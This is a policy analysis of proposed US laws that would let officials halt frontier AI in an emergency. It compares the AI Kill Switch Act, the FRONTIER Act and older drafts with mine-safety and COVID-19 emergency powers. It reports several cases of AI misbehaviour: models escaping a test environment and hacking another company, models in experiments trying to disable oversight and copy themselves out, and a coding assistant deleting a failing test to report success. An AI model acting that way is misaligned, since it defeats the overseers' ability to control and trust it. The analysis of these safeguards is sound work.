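# Standby laws that would let government halt frontier AI development in an emergency

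## What a standby power to halt AI is

A standby power is a legal power that a legislature grants in advance and that officials may use only after a particular event has occurred. American law contains many such powers. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* describes statutory powers that "remain dormant" until the President formally declares a national emergency, and that Congress can modify or take back. In 2026, several members of Congress proposed a standby power for artificial intelligence. It would let the federal government issue a halt order, which is a binding order to stop, suspend or slow the development or use of one of the most capable AI systems.

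Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because those models keep changing, people who draft laws use measurable proxies, such as the computation that went into a model, its cost, or the developer's revenue. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Roll Call (2026) described in June, would have required developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year to publish safety frameworks.

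Legal thresholds based on training cost become outdated quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that costs $100 million in computing to train today could be matched for about $11 million in two years if chip prices stayed the same, and a law with a $100 million threshold would not cover the cheaper model. A threshold based on revenue can miss a new company that trains a powerful model before it has sold anything.

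### Training and deployment

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and the result is essentially a large file. Deployment means making the finished model available to the public, business customers or the company's own staff.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, according to Barnett. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file can copy it, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that every copy is gone. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favors an international halt, concludes that governments can restrain training much more easily than use. These physical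 facts support that conclusion whether or not one favors a halt.

Stopping each is also a different legal act. An order against a training run forbids a company to carry out a computation, on machines it owns or rents, before the model exists and before anyone has been harmed. No customer loses a service, but the evidence for the order is largely a forecast, and the company may argue that the government is restricting speech. An article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) cites a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That case concerned encryption software, so the court did not decide whether a training run counts as expression.

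An order against a deployed model takes away something that people already use. Officials may have firmer evidence for such an order because they can point to real incidents, but it also burdens users who did nothing wrong. If the developer has published the weights, an order to the developer will not reach the copies. A statute that authorizes a halt to development does not automatically authorize a halt to a deployed model, or the reverse. For example, the actions named in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, all concern models that are already running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) makes the same distinction, observing that the plans AI company leaders put forward in September 2026 address the pace of development but leave open how anyone would stop a system in operation.

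### The seven parts of a standby power

Coal mining law offers a simple example of a standby power. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must order the operator to take people out of the affected area and keep them out. The legal definition of imminent danger, reprinted in the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) deskbook, is a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. Any law for halting AI would have to settle the same seven questions that this short provision does.

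| Part | Question | Answer in a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What opens the way to using the power? | An imminent danger |
| Decider | Who may use it? | An inspector acting for the Secretary of Labor |
| Finding | What must the decider determine and record? | That the danger exists, and how much of the mine it affects |
| Permitted actions | What may the order require? | Withdrawing people, with a few exceptions, and barring entry |
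| Duration | How long does the order last? | Until an inspector lifts it, with no fixed end date |
| Review | Who can overturn it, and how fast? | An independent commission, on an expedited schedule |
| Restart | What must be true before work resumes? | The danger and its causes no longer exist |

The trigger is a fact, such as gas in a tunnel. The finding is an official's recorded determination that the gas is there, which a reviewing body later examines. In a mine, an inspector can check for gas with a meter, so there is little room for the two to differ. An official looking at a training run has test results, company logs and predictions about an unfinished model, and experts may disagree about what they mean. Perez, a law professor who compares stop mechanisms on escalators, in chemical plants, on railways and in AI, divides this into two problems, how much evidence is enough and whose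 knowledge counts. The second is awkward for AI because the company that the order would bind holds much of the relevant knowledge.

A single inspector can close part of a mine because the closure affects only that mine. A halt order could cut off a service with hundreds of millions of users, which is a reason to give the decision to someone more senior or to involve more people. A statute can require concurrence, meaning that two or more officials must agree, or only consultation, meaning that the decision-maker must ask the others but can ignore their advice.

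Somebody must be able to carry out the actions the law permits. Perez had two AI models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and looked at those in which a stop was possible but absent. For deepfakes, fraud and other informational or economic harms, the missing element was mostly legal authority. For physical harms, and for agentic systems that carry out tasks on their own, it was mostly the technical means. A halt power helps with the first group but does little for the second unless the law also makes companies keep a working way to stop their systems.

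In mine law, one rule sets both how long an order lasts and when work may restart. Under the U.S. Code, the order holds until an inspector determines that the danger and the conditions behind it "no longer exist." The rule works because an operator can clear the gas or shore up the roof, and an inspector can check. Nobody has a comparable test for an AI model. An order with no end date and no agreed test could stay in place indefinitely, so drafters of emergency laws often add a sunset, a date on which an order or the power itself ends unless renewed. The restart question gets too little attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and found none that fully settled when operation may resume.

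Mine closure orders are reviewed after they take effect. The U.S. Code (2024) requires the commission to do whatever is necessary to speed up the case, but it excludes imminent-danger orders from the courts' general power to grant temporary relief during an appeal. An operator who believes the inspector was wrong must therefore stay shut until a ruling overturns the order. That trade-off is defensible when a mistaken order idles one section of a mine for a few days and a delay can kill a miner. With frontier AI, a mistaken halt and a delayed one could each do far more harm, and nobody knows well how much.

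### Licenses, moratoriums and voluntary pauses

A license requirement sets the opposite default. The company may not proceed until the government approves, and it must earn that approval each time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed something similar. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the proposal as a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail.

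Under a standby power, a company needs no permission to develop a model, and the government must justify stepping in. In ordinary times, this burdens developers much less than licensing does. However, officials may not notice an emergency, because a halt power alone gives them none of the steady information about each model that licensing provides. A standby law therefore depends on reporting or inspection duties that it may not contain.

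A moratorium has no trigger and stops an activity on the day it takes effect. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centers, the buildings that house AI chips. Koopman and Frazier object in *The problem with pausing data centers* that limiting computing "doesn't buy time for safety" and leaves politicians to ration progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than the bill. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a level that some existing models already exceed.

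Koopman and Frazier's objection applies to a moratorium but has less force against a standby power, which lets development continue until something goes wrong. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses this distinction between preparing the option to pause and pausing. People who disagree about whether to slow AI development now can still agree that the government should be able to halt it in an emergency.

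In a voluntary pause, a company chooses to stop development. No court can enforce the pause, and the company can end it at any time. Current federal arrangements are of this voluntary type. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal and no brake pedal (*Can we really put the brakes on AI development?*, The Week). Experts cited by Fortune (2026) argue that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would gain the advantage it gave up.

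A federal halt order could solve that problem among American companies by binding them all at once, if the statute allowed orders against more than one firm. It would not bind foreign companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Why enact it early, and why not

Advocates of a standby law argue that AI could advance faster than Congress can legislate. AI systems already do some AI research, and progress could accelerate as they do more. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop that produces AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Congress rarely passes laws that quickly. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, and it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries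 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to legislate before the November elections had essentially gone. Even if Congress passed a law, parts of it could take effect much later. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would make emergency halting orders available almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

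Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that people tend to misread exponential growth until it is too late to respond well. Their example is the epidemiologists who in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. The paper concludes that governments should build their capacity to act while they are still uncertain, a conclusion that Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*. Waiting might be harmful, according to Barnett, because some developments, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

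This case depends on the dangerous jump coming quickly and Congress being unable to act as fast. The first assumption is a forecast, and the second is open to doubt because Congress has sometimes passed major laws within weeks of a shock, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis.

The opposing worry is also about speed. A power that works fast skips or postpones the steps that catch errors, such as notice, a hearing and a chance to test the evidence. Some of these errors would be honest. Perez notes that even an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press, can injure riders when someone presses it for no reason. A mistaken halt order could take a working tool from hospitals and from the engineers who defend computer networks, and the damage would be done before a court had reviewed the order.

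An official might also use the power dishonestly, citing safety as a pretext to punish a company or help its competitors. This is plausible, since a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably illegal retaliation for speech, a ruling mentioned in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power*. The power may also influence companies without being used, because a company that knows the government can shut down its main product at short notice has good reason to agree to requests. Perez records that OpenAI delayed a model in 2026 at the government's request, under protest, although no statute required the delay.

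Lawyers have long worried about undefined presidential powers. In the 1952 case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson warned that such powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers," as an essay from the Civitas Institute recalls. Supporters of a standby law answer that a statute can define the power, and that without one the government will improvise. They can cite *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear when the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models in June 2026. This is a good answer, but it assumes that limits written in calm conditions will hold in an emergency, when the officials they restrain have the most reason to read them loosely.

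### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law written to halt AI. Perez reached the same conclusion in October and added that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to stop a running system. A June 2026 executive order on frontier AI states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, all still proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Lieu hopes to pass his own bill before the current Congress ends in January.

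Nobody can study how such a law has performed, so the evidence is indirect. Draft bills show what their sponsors intend. Pandemic and financial-crisis statutes, and routine stop orders in industries like mining, show how officials have used comparable powers, though never on something that could be copied onto a portable drive, as AI models can. Court rulings show how far judges allow emergency powers to go. The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial run, but it is a single case under a law meant for exports. The remaining evidence comes from incident data, simple formal models, polls and votes.

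## What the draft laws say

In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would each let a cabinet secretary halt a frontier AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt a model after it had misbehaved. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model based on a prediction that it might cause a catastrophe.

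Supporters have described the AI Kill Switch Act as broader than it is, so its wording is worth reading closely. A bill's text is the best evidence of what its sponsors would let officials do, but it doesn't reliably show what officials would do, and committees often rewrite bills before a vote.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices for cloud services. It must offer the system to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

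That last condition is ambiguous. If "such technology" means the particular model, a new model would not be covered until it had been on sale for a full calendar year or so, because it earned nothing the year before. If it means large AI systems in general, the law would cover the big companies' new models at once. The Secretary could settle the question by rule, since the bill requires an update of both coverage definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The law may also not cover a company that only publishes weights for others to download, or one that keeps its best system for its own use. Lieu's case for the bill concerns models that companies run on their own servers. He told CNBC in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

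Covered companies would have to keep a working way to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. These duties would apply even when there is no emergency. The Secretary would write the detailed rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that helps defend computer networks.

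The power to give orders is the standby part. It becomes available after a "covered incident," which can take four forms:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
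- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill gives examples of the last, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights.

Only the item about deaths and damage has a minimum level of harm, so trivial incidents could meet the others. For example, a coding assistant that quietly deletes a failing test so that it can report success has arguably pursued an unintended goal and concealed an action. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that any order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

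Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither can block it. The order may require any of the actions that companies must be able to carry out. These include suspending users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, a power that extends well beyond preventing catastrophes. The company must then preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must send Congress a report that includes the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

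A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill has no rule on whether that court may suspend the order while it hears the case, so the court's ordinary powers to do so would presumably apply.

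Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, both after notice and a hearing. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is about 15 percent of one day's sales, so the fine alone might not stop a determined firm. But the Attorney General could also seek a court order, which is much more dangerous to ignore.

A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, so in a fast-moving emergency the Secretary might first hear about the problem from the press.

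### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Days before the bill's sponsors introduced it, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, the Washington Examiner reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. OpenAI had set up the environment for cybersecurity testing, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office identified one of the models as GPT 5.6 Sol and the victim as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

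The testing matters because the AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for flaws. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. If a court agreed, the Secretary could not have ordered anything, and the company would not have had to report the hack, because the reporting duty also applies only to covered incidents.

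The government could reply that the test ended when the models got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. However, the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so a company could claim that label for a test it had failed to control. The government's argument seems stronger, because there is little reason for an exclusion that protects careful testing to cover an attack on an outsider.

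Even then, the episode would have to fit one of the four categories. Unless the damage reached $100 million, the most likely category is loss of control, and OpenAI could dispute that too. In a test of hacking skill, the developer wants the model to hack, so lawyers could argue for months about whether a model that attacked the wrong target was pursuing an unintended goal or the intended goal in the wrong place.

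The drafters probably did not have this case in mind. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), published on July 23, dated the escape to the previous week. A short amendment could close the gap by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

### What the bill leaves out

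The testing exclusion also limits how early the government can act, because much of the evidence about dangerous behavior comes from tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, cited experiments in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. He said in the announcement from Lieu's office that these experiments took place "in controlled testing," so they could not support an order under the bill.

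The exclusion makes sense because companies would have an incentive to run fewer or easier tests if a bad result could shut down a product. But a serious drawback is that the Secretary could have strong laboratory evidence that a model would resist being turned off and still have to wait until it did so in ordinary use.

The bill allows an order only after an incident "has occurred." Three of the four qualifying incidents require no death or financial loss, so the government could act before anyone was hurt, but not before the model had misbehaved. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill as a way to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm," but credible risk appears in the bill only in the passage on what companies' shutdown systems should be able to do.

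Lieu's office makes a similar mistake about Anthropic. Its announcement presents the bill as a solution to the advanced hacking abilities of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which led to the June 2026 export order. Under the bill, a dangerous ability is a covered incident only if the model hides it, so on the facts in the announcement, Homeland Security could not have used the bill against either model.

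The bill probably doesn't let the Secretary halt training runs either. Lieu's office describes it as a response to "deployed" models. A company that already sells access to one large model would be covered, and the Secretary could argue that the bill also covers its finished but unreleased models. The case for halting a training run is weaker, because none of the listed actions would stop one. The Secretary could argue that other actions are allowed, since the bill says a proportionate order "may include" those listed. But a judge reviewing a halt to a multibillion-dollar project would probably want the law to grant that power more clearly.

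The AI Kill Switch Act sets no point at which an order ends. A mine can reopen once its danger is gone, but the bill's trigger is a past event, so a company that fixed the fault completely would still have no stated right to restart. It would need the Secretary to withdraw the order, and after 60 days it could no longer challenge the original order in court.

### The FRONTIER Act

The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act is several times longer and answers most of these questions. The bill developed from the June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, credits the bill's sponsors with seven weeks of real work on the revision.

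The emergency power covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), regardless of the company's revenue. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model, either entirely or only for certain users or purposes. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that the company trains largely on the original model's outputs.

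Officials may raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This is a mistake if the trend in Barnett's estimates continues, because models as capable as those the threshold now covers would soon fall below it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means "present or impending," but it describes the risk rather than the disaster. On a literal reading, a model that poses a foreseeable risk today of a disaster five years from now would meet the definition. Mine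 law avoids this problem because its test is whether the harm could occur before a repair is made. A court might read a similar limit into the bill, but Congress could easily add one to the text.

The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time. After the provisional order, the company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left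 to issue a final order.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding about current conditions. Every order must state the conditions that would end it. The Secretary must lift the order when those conditions are met or the risk has passed. If a company asks for the order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

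The FRONTIER Act's careful procedure delays access to the courts. Except for constitutional claims, no judge may review or suspend a provisional order until a final order exists. A company could have to keep its main product offline for a month and a half based on a preliminary determination, with a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary as its only recourse. The AI Kill Switch Act has looser standards but lets the company go to an appeals court on the first day. Defying an order is also riskier under the FRONTIER Act. Its civil fine is lower, at up to $10 million per violation per day, but a willful violation can bring 10 years in prison.

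The FRONTIER Act would also make the Secretary more likely to notice an emergency. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Developers would also have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, and the bill's definition of loss of control has no general exception for testing. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it didn't have to report the Hugging Face hack. But the hack alone would not have justified a halt, because the Secretary would still have had to find a risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

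Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would discourage improvised uses of other laws. It applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction, so an official who gave another reason might avoid it. It could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both, because another law could authorize such a restriction only if it referred expressly to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not.

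Neither bill solves the problem of competition between companies. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can give orders only to the company whose system caused the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order must name one developer and describe the risk from its models. To stop an industry-wide race, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify a separate order for every company in it.

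### Older drafts and an immediate pause

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a model law in 2024 that would have allowed an industry-wide halt. *RTFB*, by thezvi, goes through it section by section. The President could declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and a longer one would need approval from Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. The head of a new AI agency could also take any other action, consistent with the law, that they thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Anyone who ignored an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years.

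Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," meaning that it would block speech before it happened. thezvi also disliked emergency powers, but argued that if the President can't order a truly dangerous AI project to stop, nobody can, which he thought absurd. This is a good argument for some emergency power, but it does little to justify one that lasts a year and includes an open-ended list of actions.

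The group's 2025 version was narrower. It exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, ten times the computing threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. Its emergency provisions included compensation for innocent parties, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). The emergency sections of the two July 2026 bills contain no similar provision. Compensation would spread the cost of a mistaken order beyond the people who depended on the model, though it wouldn't make such an order less likely. The group conceded in *Model Legislation* (2025) that its proposal was ambitious by the standards of Congress, but called it something like the minimum needed to protect humanity.

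The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, is closer to licensing than to emergency law. A developer would have to test a model and notify the Commerce Department before releasing it. An under secretary could then take up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, a list that does not include loss of control. The review begins when a developer seeks to release a model, so the bill gives the under secretary no clear way to recall one already released.

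| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A developer seeks to release a model |
| Decider | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety |
| Finding | That the incident occurred | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | That the developer has not done enough about listed risks |
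| Permitted actions | Proportionate steps, up to shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Prohibiting release |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit |
| Review | Secretary, within five days; appeals court | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; district court after a final order | Second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, 90 days each |
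| Restart | No stated test | Conditions stated in the order | A new review or successful appeal |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no trigger. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Superintelligence would stay illegal permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

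The sponsors define superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would use a weaker term for such systems, and a prosecutor might argue that some already exist. Unusually, the pause would end when the government was ready to regulate development, whatever the models were like by then. Congress could extend the pause indefinitely, without another vote on AI, by never funding the agency.

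### The shutdown mechanism as a target

A mandatory shutdown mechanism creates its own security risk. An attacker who gained control of it could turn off a service that hospitals, banks or network defenders rely on. The more quickly and completely the mechanism works, the more useful it is to an attacker. A foreign government might rather disable an American model for a day than steal it.

The sponsors don't directly answer this objection in their announcement. The closest response in it is a remark by Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argues that developers who can shut down their systems will earn customers' trust and expand faster, but he doesn't address who might seize that control.

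Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company keeps the shutdown mechanism and its own staff carry out the order. Breaking into Homeland Security's computers would therefore not by itself turn off a model. Companies that run models on their own servers can already shut them down, so the bill adds less risk than its name suggests. The Secretary must also consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

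The bill does not require companies to secure the mechanism against intruders or dishonest employees, and it includes no procedure for checking that an order is genuine. An attacker with a convincing forged order might not need to break into anything. Homeland Security could address both problems in its rules, but it would have only 90 days to write the first set.

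## How pandemic emergency laws performed in COVID-19

No official has ever used a standby power written for AI, but in early 2020 most governments had standby powers that covered disease and had to decide whether to use them. In the United States, every governor declared an emergency between February 29 and March 16. According to Davis, Dedon and colleagues in *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, most states had written their emergency laws decades earlier for short disasters. COVID-19 is the largest available test of powers enacted in advance, but it is a poor experiment because there was no state without such powers to compare against.

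### The federal powers

The main federal power is section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services determine that a disease presents a public health emergency. The determination lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it but must notify Congress within 48 hours, according to *Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a guide from the department's preparedness office (ASPR). The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that no law defines such an emergency or sets how severe it must be. The U.S. Code allows the Secretary to renew the determination "on the basis of the same or additional facts," so an emergency can continue without new evidence.

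Such a loose trigger is easier to accept because the power it activates is mild. A declaration lets the Secretary draw on reserve funds, waive some federal rules and send medical teams, but not close a business or keep anyone at home. An AI law with the same trigger would give the government a much stronger power, to halt frontier AI development.

Section 361 of the same act grants coercive powers and requires no declaration. It lets the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) make and enforce rules to stop diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines, including by detaining people who may be infected. The CDC later used it to stop evictions until the Supreme Court blocked the policy, and used a neighboring section to expel migrants at the border.

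On March 14, 2020, the CDC used its quarantine powers to stop cruise ships from carrying passengers in U.S. waters, under an order that was supposed to last 30 days. This was probably the closest thing in the pandemic to an AI halt, because a few companies run most of the cruise industry. The cruise lines' trade group had announced a voluntary pause the day before, so the order met little resistance at first. Restarting was much harder. The CDC took more than seven months to publish the steps, including trial voyages, that a company had to complete before sailing with paying passengers. The first large ship to carry paying passengers again left a U.S. port in June 2021, 15 months after the order.

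The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services issue a declaration protecting those who make, distribute or administer listed vaccines, tests and treatments from most injury claims, except those for willful misconduct. Davis and colleagues note that the COVID-19 declaration also protected emergency medical technicians and pharmacy technicians who gave vaccines. An AI company that cut off its customers to obey a halt order might want similar protection against claims for breach of contract.

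The Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, and backdated it to January 27. President Trump declared national emergencies under two other laws on March 13. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus* (2023) explains that these powers were independent, so ending one did not necessarily end the others. Congress and President Biden ended the declaration under the National Emergencies Act on April 10, 2023. The public health emergency expired on May 11, 2023, after 13 renewals, but the PREP Act declaration continued. If an AI halt law were added to existing export and emergency powers, a company might similarly get one order lifted and still be bound by another. The FRONTIER Act's clause making its own procedure exclusive is partly a defense against this.

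### The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act

States issued the orders that closed schools and businesses. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the CDC asked legal scholars to draft a law that states could copy, the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act. It would have allowed large-scale quarantine, the seizure of hospitals and businesses, mandatory vaccination, and the destruction of contaminated property without the owner's consent, according to California Healthline's *States to Consider Model Bioterrorism Legislation*.

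States acted quickly on the draft act. Lawrence Gostin, one of its drafters, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that by 2003 legislators had introduced all or part of it in 39 states, and that 22 states and the District of Columbia had passed at least part of it. A state that copied a few definitions counts the same as one that adopted the entire act, so the number of adopting states is a weak measure of how ready each was in 2020.

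New York had no such act when the pandemic began. *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics*, an article on a reform proposal for the state, suggests that clear authority in advance might have made it unnecessary for the legislature to give the governor broad new powers during the crisis. Even so, New York's stay-at-home order took effect on March 22, three days after California issued the first in the country. The virus hit New York unusually hard, which may have pushed the state to act quickly and offset any delay caused by the lack of a law.

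Puerto Rico declared an emergency on March 12 under a 2017 law, and its governor extended or modified the declaration 22 times by the end of the year, according to *Emergency powers, anti-corruption, and policy failures during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The next governor issued contradictory orders that, according to the article, misled people and increased cases. The article does not separate the effect of the orders from other factors, but a law that makes it easy to issue orders does not ensure that they are consistent.

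### Did ready powers make governments act sooner?

Murray and Murray (2022), in *Following the Science*, examined when governors issued stay-at-home orders. They followed all 50 states from March 1 to April 10, 2020, and dropped each state once its order took effect. Using the resulting 1,483 observations, each covering one state on one day, they estimated how the chance of an order on a given day varied with deaths, politics, the economy and what other states had done.

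Governors in 42 states issued stay-at-home orders, more than half of them between March 23 and 28. All 24 Democratic governors issued one, as did 18 of the 26 Republicans. The timing of orders in other states influenced governors' decisions most. A one-standard-deviation difference in that factor changed the chance of an order on a given day by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for the Democratic share of the vote and 0.4 points for deaths relative to intensive-care beds.

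These results do not prove that governors copied each other. Governors could have issued orders at around the same time because they were reacting to the same news, which was bad everywhere in late March. Deaths are a late sign of an epidemic, so this analysis would make a governor who acted on forecasts look like one who ignored the science. But *Drivers of COVID-19 stay at home orders*, which used a different method on the same 50 states, also found that political factors were the main influence on when the orders began and how long they lasted.

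Murray and Murray's study shows that governors with similar powers made very different decisions. All 50 governors declared emergencies, which mostly freed up money and waived rules, but eight never issued a general stay-at-home order. Murray and Murray did not measure each governor's legal powers, so their study cannot show whether better laws led to faster action.

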